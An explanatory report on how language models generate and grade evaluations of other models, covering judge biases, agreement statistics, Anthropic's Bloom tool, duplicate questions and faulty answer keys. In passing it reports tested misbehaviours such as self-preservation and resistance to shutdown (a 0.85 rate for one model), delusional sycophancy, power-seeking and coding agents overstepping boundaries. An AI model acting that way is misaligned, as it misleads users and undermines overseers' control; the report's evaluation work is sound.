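# When language models write and grade tests of other models: fluency bias, duplicate questions, drift and shared errors

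## How one language model sets a test and another marks it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to write replies to what a person types. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers and outside researchers test these models to compare them, track their progress and learn how often they do something harmful. People used to write most of the questions, and people or simple programs marked the answers. Language models now do both jobs in many tests.

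A test that language models write and grade has three roles. The *generator* writes the questions, the *evaluated model* answers them, and the *judge* (some authors call it a grader) scores or compares the answers. One model can fill two or all three of these roles.

This example and its numbers are invented. A team wants to know whether an assistant corrects false assumptions or goes along with them. It instructs the generator to write 50 questions that each contain a factual error, along with an answer to each, and then checks the answers. One question reads: "Since 1900 was a leap year, how many days lie between 1 February and 1 March 1900?" In fact, 1900 was not a leap year, so the right figure is 28. The evaluated model sees only the question and replies that the answer is 28 days. The judge then receives the question, the reply, a *reference answer* (an answer that the team knows to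 be correct) and a *rubric* (the written criteria for scoring). This rubric requires both the right figure and a remark that the assumption was false. The reply contains only the figure, so the judge fails it, although it would have passed under a looser rubric. A program counts 39 passes across the 50 questions and reports a score of 78%.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

The judge in this example works *pointwise*, meaning it scores one answer on its own. A *pairwise* judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models as judges, represents both as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. Here n is 1 for pointwise judging and 2 for pairwise. The result can be a score, a ranking or a selection of the best candidates.

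*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and scoring each one separately (pointwise scoring). The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 10 models make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, and every pair needs a verdict on every question. Pointwise scoring avoids that growth, but it may miss small differences, and its scores are more likely than pairwise verdicts to change if someone replaces the judge.

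When a model compares two answers, its verdict can also depend on which comes first. Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Newer judges differ widely in how much the order affects them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

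A reference answer helps most when answers are either right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. That fell to 6 when they instructed GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they gave it a solution it had produced separately. GPT-4 could therefore solve at least some of these problems, but the wrong answers had misled it. The test was very small and covered only one judge. Because GPT-4 also wrote the reference solutions, they could help only with problems it was able to solve.

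### Measuring agreement with people

How far a score of 78% can be trusted depends on whether careful people would have given the same verdicts. The simplest measure of this is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which the judge and a person choose the same label. Its weakness is that two raters who ignored the answers would still agree some of the time. The table below, again with invented numbers, shows how a person and a judge marked the same 100 answers.

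| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Person: fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The two agree on 82 + 4 = 86 answers, or 86%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. In the table pₑ is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.804, so κ = (0.86 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The low value reflects real disagreement, since the judge passed six of the ten answers that the person failed. If both raters had passed exactly half the answers and still agreed on 86, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.72.

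Kappa can also mislead when one label is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their boundaries, reports kappas for Gemini 3 Flash that range from 0.85 on one measure to −0.02 on another. Based on a reading of the judges' reasoning, the paper attributes the negative values largely to the scarcity of violations. Almost every item was in one class, so a few disagreements on the rare cases were enough to bring kappa down to zero or below. It is therefore worth checking the underlying table before discarding a judge whose kappa is near zero.

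Kappa computes pₑ from each rater's own pass rate, so if a judge is much more lenient than people are, pₑ adjusts for part of that difference. *Judging the Judges* (2024) points out that this difference is part of what a study of judges is meant to measure, and describes an alternative, Scott's pi, which pools the two raters' rates before computing chance agreement. In the table above, the two measures are almost identical because the pass rates, 90% and 88%, are so close.

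For scores on a scale, researchers often use *rank correlation*. Spearman's version ranks the answers by the person's scores and again by the judge's, then computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. The measure ignores how high the scores are, which matters if a test counts every answer at or above a cut-off. In an invented example, a person scores five answers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the judge gives each two points more. The rank correlation is 1, but with a cut-off of 7 the person counts one answer and the judge counts three.

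Studies do not all report the same measure, which makes their judges hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists nine measures in common use. Ten of the studies it covers reported Cohen's kappa, with values from 0.59 to 0.88.

### Why the method spread

Human marking is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures count how many words an answer shares with a reference text, which works poorly for open-ended questions because they have many good answers. A language model can mark thousands of such answers quickly and give an explanation for each verdict.

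Zheng and colleagues gave early evidence that a language model might mark answers well enough. They collected six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and about 3,000 votes on those answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones.

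Norman and colleagues ran 21 newer judges on the same benchmark in March and April 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Percentage agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, about the same as GPT-4's three years earlier, and kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51.

Correcting for chance, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for that gap, probably explains only part of it. Their percentages leave out the items that people called a tie, while the labels behind kappa seem to include them. For the correction alone to lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.85 to 0.51, chance agreement would have to be about 0.69, but it is only 0.50 for two raters who split their votes evenly between two answers. Including ties also lowers kappa in the 2023 figures, from about 0.70 (85% agreement against a random baseline of 50%) to about 0.49 (66% against 33%). Much of the apparent fall therefore comes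 from how hard it is to agree on what counts as a tie.

In the same study, agreement with people's preferences, which MT-Bench measures, was a poor guide to whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the kappa scores of the same 21 judges spread out from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth.

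### Bloom, a full example

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Bloom, a free tool that turns a description of a behaviour into a scored test. It tests for tendencies such as flattery, political bias or resistance to being switched off. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages.

1. *Understanding.* The researcher supplies a seed, a file that holds the description, any example conversations, the choice of models and the settings. A model reads it and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour shows itself and why it matters.
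2. *Ideation.* The generator writes scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user and the standing instructions for the evaluated model, along with an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. *Rollout.* Another model, or the same one, plays the user and any software tools, and holds the conversation with the evaluated model. It stops when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
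4. *Judgment.* The judge reads each transcript and scores the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10. A "meta-judge" then reports on the whole set.

The main measure is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. At the launch, Anthropic tested 16 models for four behaviours, running three sets of 100 conversations per model for each behaviour. One of the behaviours was "delusional sycophancy", in which a model plays along with a user's delusions, such as a belief in telepathic contact with a pet. Anthropic reports elicitation rates for this behaviour of 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.02 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

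Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the results throughout, and the Claude models came out best overall. Opus 4.1 may have favoured the Claude models, but a benchmark with a single judge cannot show whether it did. Simple favouritism would not explain all the results, since Opus 4.1 gave itself a self-preservation rate of 0.85, among the worst in the group.

Tests of this kind now inform decisions about real systems. Anthropic has used Petri, a companion tool in which one model probes another and a third scores the transcripts, in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses Petri. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also maintains a new version of Bloom.

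Bloom's *diversity* setting controls what share of the tests are distinct scenarios. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. The variations help researchers find out whether a small change in wording changes the tested model's behaviour, but the set does not amount to 50 independent tests. Gupta and colleagues found that scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave nearly the same score in every variation. In those cases the four variations add little information, and the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would give the same amount of information, is closer to ten.

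### How far Bloom's scores hold up

Nobody knows the true rate of flattery in a commercial model, so Gupta and colleagues created cases with a known answer. They gave Claude models hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as getting peppier as a conversation goes on, and ran Bloom on the altered and unaltered versions. Bloom told the versions apart for nine quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, a reading of the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

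To check the judge, the team scored 40 transcripts by hand and then had 11 models score the same transcripts. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best at the two ends of the scale, which is reassuring for a test that depends on a cut-off.

Gupta and colleagues caution that during development they had refined the judge's prompts on the failures of these same two Claude models, which probably helped both to the top of the list. The sample is also small, with little more than three transcripts for each of 12 behaviours. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and about 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5. The order of those two is therefore uncertain, but the lead of Opus 4.1 over GPT-5 looks firmer, at least with these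 prompts. All 11 judges predate Claude Opus 4.5, so the comparison does not cover Claude Opus 4.6, the judge used in the documentation examples for *Petri Bloom*, the new version from Meridian Labs.

The team also had each judge score the same transcript five times. The Claude models, particularly Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, whereas GPT-5's scores varied a good deal, especially without extended reasoning. If a judge is consistent, one run is enough to get its score, but it may make the same error every time. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were highly consistent from run to run but also strongly favoured answers in one position.

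When Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write 100 scenarios each to test for political bias, the resulting tests differed. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 wrote mostly opinion questions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 wrote mostly policy questions. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral in tone, Grok 4's leaned Democratic more often than any other model's, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. A model that stays neutral on dry policy questions but shows bias on heated ones would look less biased on GPT-5's test than on Grok 4's.

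The score also depends on which model plays the user. The artificially peppy Claude scored about six points above the normal one when most models played the user, but about one point above it when GPT-5 did. A low score can therefore mean that the model playing the user failed to bring the behaviour out.

Gupta and colleagues also advise against using Bloom to check whether a mathematical solution is right or a program works, because the judge may not be able to tell.

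### Where each fault enters

Several kinds of fault can enter at different stages and distort a score like the 78% above. Even a perfect judge cannot remove a fault in the questions. A model may write the rubric as well as the questions. In Meridian Labs' version of Bloom, the generator drafts the 1-to-10 scale for each behaviour and describes the bands 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. That scale puts a 7 at the top of a middle band, whereas the original report grouped 7 with the high scores, so the same score may not mean the same thing in both versions.

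The table returns to the invented question about the year 1900.

| Stage | Fault | How it could affect the example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Repetition, often through *mode collapse*, a generator's habit of returning to a few likely outputs | Twenty of the 50 questions concern leap years |
| Writing the questions | Unsound questions | Russia still used the Julian calendar, in which 1900 was a leap year, and the question names no calendar |
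| Writing the questions; judging | Favouritism | The generator picks errors that its own model family handles well, or the judge is kinder to that family's answers |
| Writing and applying the rubric | Rubric drift | Halfway through, the team decides that a bare "28 days" should pass, and leaves the earlier verdicts as they were |
| Judging | Fluency bias, or credit for how well an answer reads | A polished explanation of why the figure is 29 passes |
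| Judging | Shared mistakes | The judge also takes 1900 for a leap year, and overrides the reference answer |
| Repeating the test later | Judge drift, a change in the judge model or its instructions | The provider updates the judge, and the same 50 answers now score 70% |

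## Generating questions that do not repeat each other

Repetition, the first fault in that table, comes from how teams usually generate questions. To get 1,000 questions, a program sends the same request to the generator many times and collects a few questions from each reply.

### Why separate requests converge

Each request starts a new conversation, so the generator has no record of its earlier replies and draws every new one from the same probabilities. If one reply in ten concerns leap years, 200 requests will produce about 20 replies on leap years, whereas a person writing the list would have stopped after one or two. As the run continues, a growing share of new questions repeat earlier ones because the likeliest questions are soon in the set, not because the generator gets worse.

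Post-training, which turns a general text predictor into an assistant, further narrows the range of answers a model gives. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, tested open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Every copy answered 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", 20 times each. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the variety of answers to a typical request fell from the equivalent of about nine equally common answers to about two and a half after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Later stages reduced it to about two. Part of the first drop is an artefact, because a model without post-training often fails to answer the request at all. The untuned model already ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of the categories, and fine-tuning made that answer more dominant.

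Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, is a common first fix for repeated questions, but it can vary the wording more than the subject. In an invented example, a generator picks leap years 60% of the time and each of four other subjects 10% of the time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1, so 38% of the questions are still about leap years. The higher temperature also evens out the probabilities for each of the 30 or so words that follow, where the choice is mostly between ways of phrasing the same question. The generator therefore produces many differently worded questions about leap years, and at high temperatures some questions that make no sense.

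To compare texts by meaning, researchers use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two such lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that represent two texts is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. At temperature 1.0, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. At temperature 2.0 with min-p sampling, which rules out the least likely words to keep the text readable, similarity still exceeded 0.8 for 61% of pairs.

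Temperature does affect which subject some models choose. When Parikh repeated the one-word test at temperature 0, Phi-4 and several models tuned to play characters gave answers much closer to those of the other models, so much of their variety had come from randomness. But 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, ignored the setting, at least when accessed the way Parikh did.

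### Another generator may pick the same subjects

Parikh's main test suggests that adding a second generator often will not reduce repetition. Parikh put the 96 requests to 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and asked most of them eight times each. Asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time, whereas only 31% of people in an older American study named it first. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the second most common. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

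A test question leaves more room for variety than a single word, but Jiang and colleagues found overlaps between models in longer texts too. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such figures exaggerate the problem, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone even if their ideas differ. Using the same embedding model and many of the original answers, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, which is about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues report for answers from different models. Between 20% and 32% of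 these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Parikh's test avoids the objection because it counts identical words instead of using embeddings. This makes it firmer evidence, although on a much simpler task.

Generators do sometimes differ, as when the four models that wrote political-bias scenarios for Bloom produced noticeably different kinds of question. A second generator probably helps most when the request leaves room for interpretation, and least when every model has learned the same standard example. Questions may also suit the model that wrote them, which is a separate problem from repetition and another reason to use several generators.

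### How much a run of 200 requests repeats

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how often a model repeated itself when writing test questions. They sent GPT-5-mini, a small model from August 2025, 200 separate requests for five exam questions each in introductory biology and computer science. Of the 250 questions in the last 50 batches, 85 (34%) were near-duplicates, meaning that their cosine similarity to at least one question from the first 50 batches exceeded 0.85.

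Because the requests were independent, the order of the batches should not matter, and any two sets of 50 would probably overlap about as much. The count also leaves out matches with the 100 batches in between, so by this measure at least a third of the last 250 questions repeated earlier ones.

The share was much lower for other subjects, at 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4.0% for ideas about sustainable packaging. The 5.6% in the paper's abstract, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, is the average of three packaging runs, including the 4.0% run, and excludes the exam questions. The 34% comes from a single run, so it is unclear how much it would vary if someone repeated the experiment. The exam questions also come from only one generator. Parikh's panel is much newer, but it shows how models choose single words, so we cannot use it to update the 34%.

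### Filtering and steering

Lingo and Chhajer's remedy has three steps, which a program repeats for every batch.

1. *Discard obvious ideas.* The generator attaches to each idea an estimate of how likely another model would be to produce it. The program throws out anything at 10% or above.
2. *Reject near-duplicates.* The program compares the embedding of each remaining idea with those of all the ideas accepted so far, and rejects it if any similarity exceeds 0.85.
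3. *Rebuild the prompt.* The next request lists the ten most recently accepted ideas, five from the most crowded areas, and the number of ideas in each category. It also carries one of four instructions in rotation: fill the neglected categories, overturn an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from an unrelated industry, or work under an extreme constraint. The first 40% of batches explore widely and the rest fill gaps.

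They ran the packaging task with different combinations of steps to find out what each one contributes. The table shows the share of near-duplicates in the last 50 batches.

| Steps used | Runs | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.6% |
| Discard obvious ideas | 2 | 3.2% |
| Rebuild the prompt | 1 | 2.8% |
| Reject near-duplicates | 1 | 0% |
| Discard obvious ideas, reject near-duplicates | 3 | 0% |
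| Rebuild the prompt, reject near-duplicates | 1 | 0% |
| All three | 3 | 0% |

Every method that includes the filter is bound to score zero, because the filter and the measure use the same embedding model and the same similarity threshold of 0.85. Lingo and Chhajer rescored one run of each method with a second embedding model. The full method stayed at zero, but the rate for plain requests fell from 4.0% to 0.8%. The measured rate of repetition therefore depends heavily on the embedding model.

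Rebuilding the prompt reduces the share of candidates that the filter rejects. For exam questions, the filter rejected 15.5% of candidates without this step and 8.1% with it. For packaging ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose output was far more repetitive than GPT-5-mini's, rejections fell from 30.1% to 11.0%. Each comparison rests on one run, but the effect was large for both models. Lingo and Chhajer also report that the full method covered more distinct groups of ideas, with 17 or 18 per run compared with 2, 14 and 17 for plain requests, but a finer setting of the grouping method reversed this result.

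The first step seems to have filtered out almost nothing. Of 1,000 packaging ideas, 943 survived the first two steps, and the near-duplicate filter alone accounts for the other 57. The prompt had told the generator to aim for ideas below 10%, and the generator apparently labelled nearly all of them that way. With plain requests, it had labelled 852 of 1,000 ideas at 10% or above. The instruction may have produced more unusual ideas, or it may only have lowered the estimates. The estimates barely tracked how typical an idea was (a rank correlation of −0.065).

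Asking for something unusual can also make a different answer too common. When Parikh asked 44 models for any fruit, they named 4 different ones. When asked for an unusual fruit, they named 12, but 44% of the answers were durian. A filter against obvious ideas can exclude questions that a test needs, such as one on photosynthesis in a basic biology exam.

A safer way to get variety is to vary the request itself. Driouich, Cao and Thomas (2025), in *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation*, cut the text of the EU AI Act into short passages, grouped the passages by similarity, and had GPT-4o write questions from a few passages in each group. In a set of 100 questions, the average similarity between questions was 0.15, compared with 0.33 when GPT-4o received only examples and an instruction to be diverse. GPT-4.1, as judge, rated the variety of the first set 9.0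 out of 10 and the second 7.6. The temperature was 0 throughout, so the variety did not come from random sampling. The comparison covers one document and two models that are now old, but the principle does not depend on them, because a generator that receives a passage on biometric data has to write about biometric data.

### What a similarity threshold misses and wrongly removes

Exact matching is the easiest check to run, and it can find a lot of repetition. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of a large collection of model-written medical text was redundant, which a reader looking at a few records would not notice. Allowing for small differences in wording lowered the share of unique passages by only 1.5 percentage points. This looser check still compared wording, so it would have missed a passage that made the same point in new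 words.

Test questions often repeat in exactly that way. As Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, point out, measures based on shared words can miss repeated ideas, which is why Lingo and Chhajer used embeddings. Embeddings make mistakes in both directions, as three questions can illustrate:

- Was 1900 a leap year?
- Was 2000 a leap year?
- A clerk dated a letter 29 February 1900. What is wrong with it?

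The first two questions differ only in the year, so a filter may well drop one of them. But they test different parts of the rule, since a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The first and third questions test the same fact, but the third is about clerks and letters, so its similarity to the first may fall below the filter's threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well embedding similarity identifies answers that share an idea, using the same embedding model as Lingo and Chhajer. A pair of answers that shared an idea had a higher similarity than a pair that did not only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers were responses to open-ended requests, and Claude Fable 5 judged which ones shared an idea. Exam questions may be easier to separate. A cut-off of 0.8 removed 20% to 32% of distinct ideas, and a cut-off of 0.85 would remove fewer.

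The number of ideas rejected depends heavily on the cut-off. In Lingo and Chhajer's packaging runs, a cut-off of 0.80 rejected 131 of 1,000 ideas, 0.85 rejected 50, 0.90 rejected 6 and 0.95 rejected 1. No single value is right for every subject, and they recommend adjusting it for each one.

A set can also look more varied without containing more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Scores for a whole set, such as Ba and colleagues' PLDiv, are useful for comparing two sets or monitoring a long run, but a team can't use them to decide which question to drop.

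Once several models have taken the test, their results can also help identify duplicate questions. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) compares questions by their text and by how they rank the models, and finds that each method reveals overlaps the other misses. Two questions that the same models pass and fail may test the same thing in different words, but they may also just be equally hard, so a person should read both before deleting one.

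### How many questions a repetitive set is worth

Any repetition that remains makes the score less certain than the number of questions suggests. A model that knows 1900 was not a leap year will probably pass all four questions that turn on that fact, and the four results together say little more than one would. The effective sample size puts a number on this:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number in each group of related questions, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, results in the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and n_eff equals n. If ρ is 1, all the questions in a group have the same result, and n_eff is the number of groups.

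The denominator comes from adding up variances. If each result has variance σ², the sum of a group of m independent results has variance mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which brings the variance of the sum to mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The variance of the average score also grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as dividing the number of questions by that factor.

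In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions in groups of four, with ρ = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, so n_eff is about 294. The 95% margin for a score of 70% is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 2.8 percentage points with n = 1,000 and 5.2 with n = 294. A four-point difference between two versions of a model might therefore look solid if all 1,000 questions were treated as independent, but not with the effective sample size of 294.

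Weakly related questions can do as much damage if the groups are large. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 25 prompts per group with a correlation of only 0.1 also produce a factor of 3.4. The paper adds that the formula is an approximation and that a more exact model is better when testing for rare failures.

A correlation of 0.8 is high, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports one of about 0.74 between results for problems built from the same template. These were school mathematics problems with the names and numbers changed. One small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered them, and a program marked the answers. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval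 was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the right score only 51% of the time.

Sharing a source does not always matter this much. For real programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.034 across 129 submitted systems. The correlation has to be estimated from data, and it can differ between evaluated models on the same questions.

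Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a way to calculate the margin directly from the results, with no need to estimate ρ or assume that all groups are the same size:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to pass or fail the questions in a group together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. It gave a standard error three times the ordinary one on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has each mathematics problem in ten languages.

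The calculation needs a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole templates, the 95% intervals for ten templates contained the right score only 85% of the time. The questions must also be grouped correctly, because both formulas treat undetected near-duplicates as independent questions, which leaves the margin of error too narrow.

### Repetition also moves the score

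Repeated questions also give their topic extra weight, which a wider margin does not correct. Suppose that in the invented test from the start of this report, 20 of the 50 questions are about leap years and the other 30 each cover a different topic. The evaluated model passes 19 of the 20 leap-year questions and 20 of the other 30, so it scores 39 out of 50, or 78%. If each of the 31 topics counts equally, the score is (0.95 + 20) / 31, or about 68%.

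The wider margin would still be centred on 78%. Generating another 500 questions with the same model would make matters worse, because the margin would shrink around a figure that mostly reflects how often the model writes questions about leap years.

Qiu's programming data contain a milder, real case. Sampling software projects with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each had, gave an average score three to four points below the score on the full benchmark. Neither weighting is always correct, so the team has to choose one that suits the purpose of the test instead of accepting the proportions the generator happens to produce. If a third of users ask about leap years, a third of the questions should be about leap years.

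### Finding, removing and reporting duplicates

The following procedure combines these methods. The sizes in it are rules of thumb.

1. **Plan the coverage first.** List the topics and decide how many questions each one needs. Give every request its own topic or source passage, and include the questions already written on that topic. A fixed list also avoids a problem that Lingo and Chhajer ran into when the generator named its own categories: it invented 707 labels for 950 ideas, so almost every category looked neglected.
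2. **Remove exact copies.** Ignore capitals, punctuation and spacing. Mark questions that differ only in a name or number as possible duplicates, but do not delete them yet.
3. **List the closest pairs.** Embed each question together with its reference answer, and find its five nearest neighbours in the whole set. Comparing questions only within a batch would miss the repetition between batches.
4. **Set the cut-off by reading.** Take about 200 pairs from across the range of similarity. For each, have a person decide whether a model that passes one question would almost certainly pass the other for the same reason. Choose an upper threshold above which nearly all pairs are duplicates and a lower one below which hardly any are, and have someone read the pairs in between.
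5. **Group the duplicates and keep one from each group.** Check large groups by hand, because a chain of similar pairs can join two questions that have little in common. Pick the survivor at random or by a rule fixed in advance, never by how the evaluated model did on it. Deliberate variations, such as those that Bloom's diversity setting produces, can stay if they keep a shared group label.
6. **Fill the gaps and check again.** Replacement questions come from the same generator and can repeat the old ones.
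7. **Look at the results.** Once several models have taken the test, read the pairs of questions on which they nearly all passed or failed together. Add any duplicates to the groups, then calculate the clustered standard error.
8. **Report what the score rests on.** Give the number of questions written, the number kept and the number of groups, along with the embedding model, the thresholds and the share of the largest topic. If weighting the topics equally changes the score, give both figures. An invented example: "1,000 questions written, 640 kept in 520 groups; largest topic 9%; score 71% ± 3.8 points, or 67% with topics weighted equally."

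## Checking that the questions are sound and do not favour their author

Removing near-duplicates does not fix faulty questions. The invented question about February 1900 could be faulty in several ways. Its answer key might say 29 days, so correct answers would be marked wrong. In a multiple-choice version, one option might contain a hint, such as "28, because 1900 was not a leap year". The question doesn't name a calendar, although the answer depends on which one is used. It may also test the wrong thing, because a model that answers 28 for every February gets the right figure without noticing the false assumption.

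### Faults in single questions

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), mostly at Anthropic, used language models to write tests of 154 behaviours, from extraversion to a stated desire for power. For most behaviours, one model wrote statements that a person with a given trait would agree or disagree with, and a second model kept those whose "agree" or "disagree" labels it was most confident about. Paid workers then checked samples from 133 of these evaluations, three workers to an example. By majority vote, they judged 95.7% of the labels correct.

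The effect of the remaining 4.3% is easy to work out if the errors are random. Suppose that a model shows a behaviour at a true rate t, and that a share e of the labels on two-option questions is the wrong way round. The measured rate is then

r = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

With e = 0.043, a true rate of 90% comes out as 86.6% and a true rate of 10% as 13.4%. Random errors therefore pull every score towards 50% and shrink the differences between models by about 9%.

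Faults that follow a pattern can do more damage. When Perez and colleagues asked a model for statements that the philosopher Derek Parfit would disagree with, they often got ones that almost anyone would reject, such as support for slavery. The labels were right, but the questions did not test specifically for Parfit's views. The team also warned that a model cannot write good questions about facts it does not know. *Ask-E* (2026) makes the similar point that a model that writes both question and answer normally has to be more capable than one that only answers.

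In 2024, researchers in an AI safety training programme re-examined about 24,500 multiple-choice questions from Anthropic's collection, covering 16 subjects such as power-seeking. People had written roughly a third of the questions, so the researchers could compare these with the model-written ones.

| Measure | How it works | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in answers | Compare how often a model shows the behaviour on each set | 14 points on average for GPT-3.5, 23 for Claude 3 Haiku |
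| Separation by meaning | See whether a simple classifier can tell the sets apart from their embeddings | 99% separable |
| Quality score | GPT-4o mini scores each question from 1 to 10 | 8.1 for model-written questions, 7.2 for human-written ones |
| Limit test | Tell a model to show the behaviour as much as possible, then as little as possible | A narrow range often pointed to confusing or mislabelled questions, or ones the model refused to answer |

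Reading the questions revealed faults that did not show in the averages. Some options ended in "(CORRECT)" or "(DON'T PICK THIS)", some entries had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. Two categories, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, had reversed answer keys. This casts doubt on the most striking result, in which Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. If the 88% comes from the reversed key, the true figure is 12%, which is 13 points lower than on the human-written questions.

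The researchers then generated new questions with a more recent model, and the average gap fell to 2 or 3 points. They had to give the generator the topics of the human-written questions to get it that low, so at least part of the gap came from differences in topic. All the models in this comparison are now old, and leaked hints are probably rarer today, but checking for them takes only a simple text search.

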